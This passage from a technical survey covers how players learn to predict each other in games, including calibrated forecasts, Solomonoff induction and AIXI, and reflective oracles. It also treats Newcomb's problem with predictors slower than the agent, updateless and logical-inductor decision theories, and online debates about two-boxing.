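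Foster and Young (1996) had tried another solution in *Learning with Hazy Beliefs*, where players choose exact best replies but their beliefs are slightly random. In the game with prizes, B shows tails when she thinks A's chance of heads is above 52.4%, and heads when she thinks it is below. If random variation puts her belief below that level 47.6% of the time, she shows heads with the equilibrium probability, although she is almost never indifferent. A can then forecast those odds accurately. The drawback is that two players with the same evidence may disagree, because their beliefs are partly random.

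Players can even come close to equilibrium without predicting anyone. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes players who respond only to their own payoffs and need not know that they have an opponent. In any finite two-player game, their round-by-round behaviour comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

### Calibrated forecasts

Another reply is that requiring players to predict an opponent's actual strategy is too strict. In the game with prizes, A can't see B's tastes, so it may be unreasonable to expect A to know that B is certain to show tails. Nachbar accepts that the requirement can be too strict when payoffs are private, and suggests asking instead whether players learn how an opponent's strategy depends on that opponent's payoffs.

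Calibration is an even weaker requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if heads comes up in about 30% of the rounds with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. No deterministic forecaster can guarantee this, because Legg's contrary target always shows the side the forecast rates less likely, so every forecast would be far from the actual frequency.

In the late 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee calibration by randomizing. Suppose the forecaster chooses privately between a 49% and a 51% forecast of heads. The opponent must move without knowing which it chose, so it cannot make heads follow one forecast and tails the other. If the opponent starts to favour heads, the forecaster raises both numbers.

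Foster and Vohra also showed that if all players choose best replies to calibrated forecasts of each other, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. This set includes every Nash equilibrium and often much else, so the result narrows down the players' behaviour less than convergence to Nash equilibrium would. Calibrated forecasts can also miss obvious patterns. Against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, a constant forecast of 50% heads is calibrated, although a player who noticed the alternation could win every round.

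## Universal predictors that model one another

Nachbar showed that it is hard to find a large model class that contains the best responses of the players who use it, but small classes of this kind exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. Once someone has defected, the other player will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to choose when to defect first. The best response is therefore in the class, whatever probabilities a player gives to its strategies.

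Adding tit-for-tat to the class destroys this property. A player whose opponent has just defected may now do best to cooperate once, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will return to cooperation, but no strategy in the class does that. For more than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer published their theorem in 1993, nobody found a large class that contained its own best responses.

### Predicting with every program

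The class of all programs is an obvious candidate. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s and 1970s, gives every program an initial probability and updates by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis whose shortest program has 1,000 bits starts with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a target follows such a program without randomness, the usual guarantee for Bayesian predictors implies that the predictor can give even odds on the target's next action in at most about 1,000 rounds. This holds even for the target with a secret key, because a 128-bit key makes its program only 128 bits longer.

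No computer can carry out this method exactly, because it would have to work out which programs will never produce another symbol. It can only run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the initial probabilities of those that have reproduced the data. This total rises towards the right value, but there is no way to tell how far below it remains. A probability is called lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below like this. Solomonoff's model class contains every predictor whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. His mixture of these predictors also has lower semicomputable probabilities, so, as a pure predictor, it belongs to its own model class.

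AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a mixture of this kind to predict the results of its actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. To show heads, it must establish that heads has a higher expected reward than tails. If it can only approximate these rewards and they are very close, further computation could always reverse their order, so no program can approximate AIXI's choices from below.

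When two AIXI agents play each other, each considers every program, but its opponent is not among them, so the usual guarantee for Bayesian predictors does not apply (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). The agents may still predict each other well in an easy game, but this is not guaranteed.

Adding the missing opponent does not solve the problem. If A adds B's strategy to its model class, A's own best response may change. B then has to add A's new strategy, which may change B's best response, and so on. A device that solves the halting problem would let both agents work out the choices of a nearly optimal version of AIXI, but they would need a stronger device to predict each other, and agents with that device would need a stronger one still.

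### An oracle for machines that use it

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer itself. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to that same oracle. They wanted a foundation for game theory that treats other players as ordinary parts of an agent's environment, like rocks or clouds.

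A reflective oracle answers queries about whether a given machine, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given fraction p. The machine can toss coins and can also query the oracle.

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer or choose at random, with any odds.

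Some machines may run forever without any output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and runs forever with probability 20%. When asked whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes if p is below 30% and no if p is above 50%. Between those values, the original definition lets the oracle switch from yes to no at any single cutoff. A cutoff of 40% treats half of the 20% as output 1 and half as output 0. A program can locate the cutoff to within 1/1024 by repeated halving with ten queries.

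The third rule lets the oracle handle a contrary machine. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then a would be 1 and the machine would never output 1.
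- If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then a would be 0 and the machine would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a must be 1/2. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, and the machine outputs 1 half the time. The oracle's probabilities depend on the machine. If the machine asked about a probability of 30% instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time. If it asked about 1/2 twice and output 1 only after two noes, the oracle would have to answer yes about 29% of the time, because each no would then have probability 0.71, and 0.71² is about 1/2.

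A contrary machine therefore cannot make the oracle wrong, but the oracle gives only correct probabilities and cannot predict what the machine will do on a particular occasion.

### Why consistent answers exist

A list that gives the probability of yes for every query determines how all the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is such a list that is correct about the machines that use it.

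For the contrary machine, the list has a single entry, a. The correct value is 1 if a is below 1/2 and 0 if a is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every value from 0 to 1 is correct. A graph of the correct value against a stays at 1, drops vertically to 0 at a = 1/2, and stays at 0 after that. It crosses the diagonal, where the correct value equals a, halfway down the drop. Without random answers, the graph would have a gap instead of the drop and would not cross the diagonal. Scriven's pollster failed because the voters' response to the forecast had such a gap.

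Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent list for any finite set of machines that always stop, however they refer to one another. An extension of the theorem covers the infinite list of all queries. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

The fixed-point proof does not show how to find an oracle. Leike and colleagues give a search that does:

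1. Put all queries in a fixed order. At stage k, guess the probability of yes for each of the first k queries, in steps of 1/2ᵏ.
2. Run the machines in those queries for k steps, using the guessed answers. Reject the guess if a machine's behaviour already contradicts it.
3. Move to stage k + 1 by adding one query and halving the step size. If every way of doing this leads to a contradiction, go back and change an earlier guess.

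Each stage has only finitely many possible guesses, and at least one reflective oracle exists, so the guess at each stage changes only finitely often. The search therefore settles on a reflective oracle. This makes that oracle limit-computable, meaning that successive approximations approach the right answers, but with no signal that they are close. The search is also impractically slow, with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible guesses at stage ten, when it has reached only the first ten queries.

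No reflective oracle is fully computable. If one were, a machine could compute the oracle's odds for a query about itself instead of asking the oracle, and then deterministically do the opposite. Leike and colleagues also prove that a reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem, because its random answers give too little information about which machines halt.

### Agents inside their own model class

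Two players can use a reflective oracle to reason about each other without an endless loop. In a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, player A does best to show heads when player B's chance of showing heads is above 10/21, and B does best to show tails when A's chance of showing heads is above 11/21. Each player can be a machine that asks the oracle whether the other's chance of heads is above the relevant threshold and then plays the better option.

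If B's chance of heads were above 10/21, A would always show heads, so B would never show heads. If it were below 10/21, A would always show tails, so B would always show heads. B's chance must therefore be exactly 10/21, and by the same reasoning A's must be 11/21. These are the equilibrium odds that Foster and Young's players failed to learn. Here the odds come from the oracle's random answers. Neither machine computes them or contains an instruction to randomize.

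More complicated agents can similarly use a single oracle query to compare their options, whereas an ordinary program might never finish the comparison. Suppose an agent values heads at V and tails at W, both between 0 and 1. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V − W)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If V is 0.7 and W is 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the oracle answers yes. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

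Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a model class that contains its own best responses. The class consists of every machine with access to that oracle, which fills in the missing probability for machines that may not stop. It includes all computable strategies, a Bayesian mixture of all its members, and the agent that responds optimally to that mixture. Two such agents can therefore each include the other among their hypotheses.

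### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth ensures that players accurately forecast what actually happens, but it does not ensure that they play well if they are also unsure about their environment. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies. Player A, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while player B always shows heads. A wins two rounds in three but could win them all by always showing heads, and B could win them all by showing the opposite of A's coin each time.

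Suppose each player starts out nearly certain that departing from its routine would bring it zero reward forever. Each learns to predict the other's moves perfectly and assigns the true environment some probability. But neither departs from its routine, so neither finds out that its fear is unfounded. As with grim trigger, a player can get the evidence it needs only through an experiment that it expects would lose it too much reward.

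Thompson sampling makes the agent run such experiments. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a stretch of rounds, and then picks again. Each stretch has to cover most of the future the agent cares about. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 44 rounds cover 99% of it. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, then for any ε above zero, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable game with any number of players, even if they start without knowing that they have opponents.

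The standard is lenient because it compares each player with the best it can still do given past play. For example, once an agent has tested grim trigger by defecting, defecting forever counts as optimal, even though the agent earns 1 point a round and could have earned 3 by always cooperating.

### Bayesian players in a known game

The 2016 paper also applies Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to claim that ordinary Bayesian players who know the game reach an approximate equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) fills gaps in that argument by constructing the mixture of strategies that the theorem needs and checking the theorem's conditions. It also extends reflective oracles to players with more than two possible actions and gives fuller proofs of the results for unknown games.

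Wyeth and colleagues' new theorem concerns a computable game repeated forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move and starts with a prior that covers all strategies in the class. All players use the same reflective oracle. With probability one, their play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. Unlike the 2016 paper's result, the theorem does not require the players to know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually show heads at random about half the time, although Bayesian players never have to randomize.

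Wyeth and colleagues explain that this does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, under which no class can be learnable, consistent and diverse, because their class fails one part of diversity. That part requires every strategy that randomizes to have a similar one that does not. Their counterexample is a strategy that goes through a numbered list of all the machines in the class. In round t, it uses the oracle to find which move machine t is more likely to make after the same history, and makes the other one. Every strategy in the class that never randomizes is on the list, so it disagrees with the counterexample in at least one round. The counterexample is also on the list, and it has its own round, where it is a contrary machine and shows heads or tails at even odds.

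Foster and Young's theorem does not apply for a different reason. It covers almost every draw of payoffs from a continuous range, but numbers drawn this way are almost never computable, and Wyeth and colleagues assume computable payoffs, such as those with finitely many decimal places. Foster and Young's proof also relies on players almost never being exactly indifferent between two moves. In Wyeth and colleagues' setting, the oracle can make players indifferent, because it assigns the missing probability for machines that may not stop, and this affects the players' forecasts.

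### Agents that also predict themselves

AIXI plans by considering all its possible future actions, as a chess program searches through future moves. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own future actions from its past behaviour, then picks the best current action assuming those predictions hold. For the predictions to become accurate, its model class must include Self-AIXI, and Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective-oracle class meets this requirement.

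Meulemans and colleagues show that accurate forecasts do not always lead an agent to act optimally. An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never learn to do so, even if its model class includes the truth. For example, suppose an agent that plans one step ahead earns half a point a round from its usual action, but can give up one round's earnings for a chance to collect 10 points in the next. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that it would go on to collect them, it values giving up the round at only 0.1 points and keeps to its usual action. It would in fact collect the points, but it never gives up the round and so never tests its forecast. Their theorem shows that such failures occur for some ways of encoding programs, which disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic model classes would cause them. Agents that plan further and further ahead as time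 passes avoid the problem.

Self-AIXI models itself and its environment separately. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and predicts the agent's actions and observations. The agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then earns 3r on average and defecting earns r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r, so cooperating is better if r is above 2/3. If the agent treats the other player's choice as fixed, defecting always earns exactly one point more. The first calculation follows evidential decision theory, and the second follows causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about. Meulemans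 and colleagues use the evidential approach, and their prediction that agents like this will cooperate depends on it.

A Solomonoff-style prior makes such similarities plausible from the start. Two unrelated agents with 1,000-bit programs take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one agent take 1,000 bits plus an instruction to copy. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the prior gives roughly one chance in a million that the other agent is a copy. About 20 bits of evidence raise this to about even odds, for example 20 moves that a copy would certainly make and other agents would make half the time.

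Meulemans and colleagues' main new theorem is that such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their model class contains the true universe and they give every possible history some probability. In this equilibrium, each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, two agents that always defect may each believe that cooperating would not stop the other from defecting, and neither will find out whether this is true. An equilibrium based on the real similarities between agents requires further conditions.

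To show that a suitable model class exists, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle class to whole universes. They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about one mixture of all the machines that use it, such as whether the mixture gives the next bit more than a 70% chance of being 1. This oracle leaves out machines that never produce another bit, whereas a reflective oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily. However, all agents must share the same prior, and each machine can make only a limited number of queries before each bit it outputs. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, although that number may grow.

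### One oracle for all players

All these results for several agents assume that the agents use the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, because many different lists of answers are consistent. Suppose two players, A and B, both gain if they show different sides of a coin, and each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads. Three lists are consistent: the first leads A to show heads and B tails, the second leads A to show tails and B heads, and the third leads each to show heads half the time. If both players use an oracle with the first list, they always show different sides. If A's oracle has the first list and B's has the second, both show heads.

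The shared oracle thus provides the coordination that Nachbar thought players need before the game in order to learn. The players need a common source of answers about what any given strategy would do, but they do not have to know which strategies their opponents will use.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption for people. They consider it more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and suggest that it might also suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is unnecessary if a player's opponents don't use an oracle, because the class contains every computable strategy whichever oracle the player uses. But an equally powerful rational opponent that used a different oracle might fall outside the class.

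### Finite versions

Alex Appel's resource-limited reflective oracles (2018) cover only machines with a fixed limit on running time. A machine limited to T steps can write queries of at most T symbols, so only finitely many queries matter, and a computer can find nearly consistent answers to them in finite time. A machine can query the oracle about another machine that has the same time limit. In Lewis and Richardson's dispute with Scriven, each side could predict the other only by having more time. A shared oracle removes that requirement, because a query takes much less time than running a copy of the other machine.

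Someone still has to compute the oracle's answers. With a limit of 100 binary symbols, there are about 10³⁰ possible queries. Finding consistent answers can be difficult even for a small set of queries, because players that query an oracle about each other's moves end up playing an equilibrium. A fast general method for finding the answers would also find equilibria quickly.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou published strong evidence in 2009 that no efficient method can find a Nash equilibrium in every finite game. Every such game has an equilibrium, so the difficulty is in finding one. They compared the search with following a path through a network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out, and the path starts at a junction with no street leading in. The path must end, because it can never return to a junction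 it has already passed. But if the junctions have 100-bit labels, it may pass through as many as 10³⁰ of them, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium to high precision in games with three or more players is as hard as finding the end of such a path. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. As with ciphers, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because linear programming solves them in polynomial time, so matching pennies would be easy to solve even if the coin had a thousand sides. A game in which the players' interests partly coincide may not be easy to solve.

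## Newcomb's problem with a predictor slower than the agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice that someone else has already predicted. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it forecast that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the player would take both. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy describes the predictor, usually called Omega, as very smart or having a computer huge enough to simulate the player.

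| | Omega forecast one box | Omega forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever Omega predicted, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If Omega predicts either choice correctly with probability r, taking one box yields $1,000,000r on average, and taking both yields $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − r). Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box when r is above 50.05%.

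Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. If Omega simulates the player, the same program runs in two places and must give the same output in both. The player should therefore pick the output that pays most when both copies produce it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version of UDT in which the agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looks for a proof that some choice leads to each, and makes the first choice for which it finds one. When Omega simulates it, this agent finds no proof that any choice leads to $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box leads to $1 million.

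### A predictor that the agent can simulate

Gary Drescher asked what happens when the agent has the bigger computer. His predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal version in 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". His predictor searches through short proofs and fills the opaque box only if it finds one showing that the agent will take one box. The agent uses the proof-based method above and can search through much longer proofs. The outcome follows in four steps:

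1. The agent has time to trace the predictor's whole search, so it can prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both leads to $1,001,000, the best payoff on its list. It takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000, from taking both. It takes both.
4. The agent therefore never takes one box, and a predictor with sound axioms cannot prove that it does. The box stays empty.

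The agent leaves with $1,000. A program that took one box without calculating would be easy for the predictor to analyse and would leave with $1 million.

Drescher's agent, like Scriven's contrary target, computes the forecast before acting, but it then does what the predictor expects instead of something else. A forecast of one box could not come true, because the agent would discover it and take both. Only a forecast of two boxes, which leaves the opaque box empty, can come true. The predictor can easily reach this forecast despite its slow computer, because steps 1 to 3 are a short argument that covers the agent's entire calculation.

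### A predictor that runs the agent for N steps

Slepnev later studied a predictor that uses simulation instead of proof. In his limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program has not finished by then, the predictor assumes the agent will take both boxes. The agent therefore gets the million only if it decides on one box within N steps.

An agent that simply takes one box has no difficulty, but it is harder to write a general program that works out the right choice from a description of the problem. Such a program succeeds if it has an oracle for the halting problem and the predictor can simulate the oracle's answers. The oracle does all the searching, so the agent runs briefly and can prove that the predictor will see it finish.

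Without an oracle, the agent fails whenever N is algorithmically random, which means that no description of N is much shorter than N itself. Suppose N is a random number with 100 binary digits. The predictor's source code must contain those 100 bits in some form, and any proof about the problem must quote the source code, so every useful proof is longer than 100 bits. An agent that tries possible proofs in order of length must first go through all strings of up to 100 bits. There are about 2¹⁰¹ of these, which is more than N, so the predictor stops before the agent finds a proof. A larger N does not help, because doubling N makes the shortest proof one bit longer, which doubles the search.

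The argument fails if N has a short definition. The number 10^(10^(10³)) takes only a few characters to write but is far larger than the number of steps needed to find a proof of ordinary length. Slepnev describes an agent that succeeds in such cases by reasoning about its own running time. It looks for proofs of statements like "if I take one box and finish within this many steps, I get $1 million".

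The agent has to guard against misleading proofs. As a comment on *A model of UDT without proof limits* explains, an agent that will choose option 2 can eventually prove this by simulating itself. It can then prove that option 1 leads to any payoff, because a false statement implies everything. To avoid acting on such proofs, the agent follows its first search with a much longer one. If the useful proof has L characters, the second search might cover proofs of up to 10^L characters. With ten different characters and L = 900, that means about 10^(10⁹⁰⁰) strings. An N of 10^(10^(10³)), which equals 10^(10¹⁰⁰⁰), leaves the agent enough time to finish the search and get the million.

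No physical predictor could run for that long, but the result is interesting because the agent treats its running time as something it can choose. Slepnev notes that such a program could also decide to waste time, or to run for an even number of steps, if its payoff depended on that. In the limited predictor problem, an agent never does worse by making the same choice sooner.

### Stronger axioms instead of more speed

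Two further versions of the problem separate speed from the ability to trust the other side's proofs. Both use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves about whole numbers is true, while PA cannot even prove that ZFC is free of contradictions. In each version, one side searches all proofs in PA and the other searches only ZFC proofs up to a fixed length.

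| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's search is limited, so it always ends and PA can prove what the agent does. ZFC can show in a few lines that PA can prove this, and also that everything PA proves is true. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will forecast one box if and only if the agent takes one box, which gives it a short proof that taking one box yields $1 million. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box.

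In the second version, the predictor's search is limited, and the agent can trace it. The agent then takes both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, as in Slepnev's formal version. Because ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, the predictor finds it and leaves the opaque box empty.

The successful agent knows that the forecast will be right but cannot compute it before deciding. The unsuccessful agent can compute the forecast but has no proof that the predictor's axioms are reliable. The second agent is arguably right to take both boxes, since as far as it knows, a predictor using unverified axioms might forecast anything. Oddly, though, it can prove that taking one box would leave it with nothing, and this is true only because it will not take one box.

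### A game in which the weaker player wins

Soares and Fallenstein describe another game of Slepnev's, in which being simulated is an advantage. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, and the human, who cannot simulate the agent, knows it is a powerful predictor. She therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does.

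Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can hurt an agent. In the comments on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, readers compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who cannot swerve beats any opponent who wants to live, and so would a car with a rock on its accelerator. Another comment noted that the result would be the same if one player showed their number and left the room before the other chose. Being predictable gives the human the benefit of moving first without having to announce her choice.

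The opponent's forecasts do not need to be perfect. The post also includes a smaller version in which the numbers run from 0 to 3, so the real choice is between 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns $1 against either number. Writing 2 earns $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the opponent also writes 2. If the opponent is right with probability p, writing 2 earns $2p on average, which beats writing 1 whenever p is above one half.

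The agent might do better by resolving never to write less than 5. If the human writes 9 anyway, the resolution costs the agent $1. If she knows about the resolution and writes 5, the agent receives $5. The resolution therefore pays only if she responds by writing 5 at least one time in five. She also has to know about it in advance, although by assumption she cannot simulate the agent.

### Choosing before computing

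Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent in Newcomb's problem could similarly resolve to decide quickly, using a small fraction of its computing power, so that the slower predictor can follow the decision. The agent could still simulate the predictor afterwards, as long as the result no longer affected its choice. A standard proof-based agent cannot do this, because it acts on the best proof it finds, even if it can prove that acting on long proofs makes it poorer.

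Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved statements, offer one way to formalise deciding early. Abram Demski's post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes this approach. On day n the agent uses the inductor's probabilities from an earlier day f(n), where f grows slowly, to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do after any later observation. It then follows that policy whatever it computes afterwards. On day f(n) the inductor may not yet have determined the predictor's forecast but may have learned that such forecasts are usually right, which favours taking one box. Inductors can also learn that a predictor with stronger axioms is reliable, which the proof-searching agent above could not do.

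Choosing f involves a trade-off that Demski finds troubling, and no principle determines which f is right. If f grows too fast, the agent already knows the forecast when it picks its policy, but if f grows too slowly, it picks the policy in near ignorance. With f(n) = log₂ n, for example, the agent on day 1,048,576 is still relying on its beliefs from day 20.

An agent might instead learn from experience that taking one box pays better. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this can fail against a predictor that is no stronger than the agent. The agent chooses between $5 and $10, and also receives a reward for being predicted to take the $5, say $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to that choice. To learn what each choice brings, the agent experiments on 2% of days, picking either amount with equal probability. It uses pseudorandom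 numbers, so the predictor cannot tell which days these are.

If the agent normally takes the $5, the predictor gives this a probability of 99%, and the agent earns $104 a day. On the 1% of days when it takes the $10 as an experiment, it earns $109, so it learns that the $10 is better and switches. The predictor then lowers its probability for the $5 to 1%, and the agent's usual income falls to $11. Experiments with the $5 now earn only $6, so the agent never switches back. The agent loses money in this game because the predictor is too weak to foresee the experiments. With a stronger predictor, an experiment with the $5 would earn $105, and one with the $10 would earn $10.

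Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns policies that should ignore something the agent knows. The agent can see a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a strong predictor cannot. The agent again takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also receives $100 if the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0, for an average of $57.50. But an agent that sees a 0 gains nothing by taking the $5, and one that sees a 1 cannot change what it would have done otherwise. An agent that decides after seeing the bit therefore takes the $10 every time and earns $10. Poker players face the same problem when they have to play some weak hands as if they were strong.

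A Bayesian agent could solve this by choosing its policy with the beliefs it had before seeing the bit. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no such prior to use. Its early beliefs may be badly wrong about simple logical facts, which is also why Demski's choice of f matters so much.

Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm that compares choices by their expected payoffs under logical uncertainty and aims to decide early enough for the predictor to follow. One reader asked what happens if the predictor uses stronger axioms. The agent might then treat its own decision to take both boxes as evidence that those axioms are inconsistent, and so that the predictor could have filled the box anyway. Mennen had no proof that this would not happen. He came to think that the algorithm would behave well only if the agent did not trust itself too much, and such limited trust would be disastrous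 in problems that require a series of decisions. The algorithm would also need changes for tasks in which only part of the answer should come early, such as choosing a box and also reporting the result of a long calculation.

Asymptotic decision theory, also proposed by Garrabrant, applies to long series of similar decisions. The agent considers models of how its payoff depends on its strategy, keeps those that fit what happens under the strategy it actually uses, and follows the one that predicts the highest payoff. In comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Demski describes a similar difficulty with a slow predictor. While the agent takes both boxes, a model in which taking one box would yield the million looks attractive, because nothing the agent sees refutes it. Once the agent takes one box, a model in which the box would stay full even if the agent took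 both looks better still. The agent may therefore never settle on a choice. Demski grants that the theory does not claim to cover such problems, because they fall outside its definition of a "fair" problem.

### The case for taking both boxes

An agent that can simulate the predictor knows what is in the opaque box, so by taking only that box it would give up $1,000 and gain nothing. This undermines one reply to a common argument for taking both boxes in the original problem. According to that argument, a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise the player to take both, whatever it contained. A defender of taking one box can reply that the player has no such friend and must choose without that information, but an agent that can simulate the predictor already has it.

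Kosoy was never convinced that the purely logical form of the problem is fair. She once joked about a "predictor" that consists of the single line "return DEFECT", with a comment to the effect that it defects only because it knows the other player will. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is a predictor that always leaves the opaque box empty. Everyone should take both boxes against this predictor, whatever reason is given for its behaviour. Demski agrees that a predictor can be so weak that an agent should ignore it.

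By contrast, the predictors in this section treat different programs differently. A program that always takes one box is better off than one that always takes both if its chance of a full box is more than 0.1 percentage points higher. With Kosoy's joke predictor, the chance is the same for both programs. With Slepnev's, it is zero for the program that takes both boxes and one for the program that takes one. The problem is unfair only if a fair problem must pay agents solely for what they choose, regardless of how they choose it.

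This still does not show that the fast agent should take one box once it has computed the forecast. A defender of two-boxing can accept that the one-box program earns more and reply that the predictor rewards irrational programs. Soares and Fallenstein observe that causal decision theory itself recommends changing one's program before the predictor examines it, when that is possible. The disagreement is about an agent that had no chance to do so. Whichever side is right about that agent's choice, someone writing a program that will face such predictors should write one that takes one box.

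### Learning from repeated play

In the same comments, Kosoy also argues that decision theory cannot start from an agent that simply knows how Omega behaves, because a realistic agent has to learn this, normally over many rounds. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, an ordinary learning program ends up taking one box because doing so earns more money, and it comes to treat taking one box as the cause of the million appearing.

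Demski asked what would happen in Newcomb's problem if the predictor were much slower than the agent. Kosoy replied that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent ends up taking one box, because it can model the predictor completely and sees that repeatedly taking one box will lead the predictor to fill that box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent ends up taking both boxes.

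Demski then supposed the rounds are so far apart that the agent cares little about the next one. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking one box costs $1,000 now and brings $1 million next round. This is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. If the predictor fills the box only after 100 one-box choices in a row, this threshold rises to about 93 cents. Kosoy thought an agent below the threshold should take both boxes, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later.

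Demski did not think impatience was the real issue. If both sides can think before the first round and have each other's source code, the predictor might get even the first forecast right by studying smaller problems of the same kind. An agent that predictably takes one box would then receive more in that round, however little it cares about the future.

Kosoy doubted that a predictor much weaker than the agent could be reliable in the first round, since the agent could compute the forecast and do the opposite. She also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable. If the agent had met many similar predictors, it would again have learned that taking one box leads to a full box. Demski answered that the agent could make itself unpredictable but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect that it will. An agent could also practise on small problems before the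 first round and find that deciding early sometimes leads to a better outcome, because a slower predictor can see an early decision.

Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described how her own learning agents could do it. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and simulates it. The forecast is right as long as the agent runs no program that is too demanding for the predictor to simulate. The agent can learn the hypothesis that if it runs no such programs and takes one box, the box will be full. Under this hypothesis, the agent earns $1 million a round, and no other strategy does better if the predictor cannot be exploited. The agent therefore learns to avoid such programs and take one box.

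### Programs that cooperate by proof

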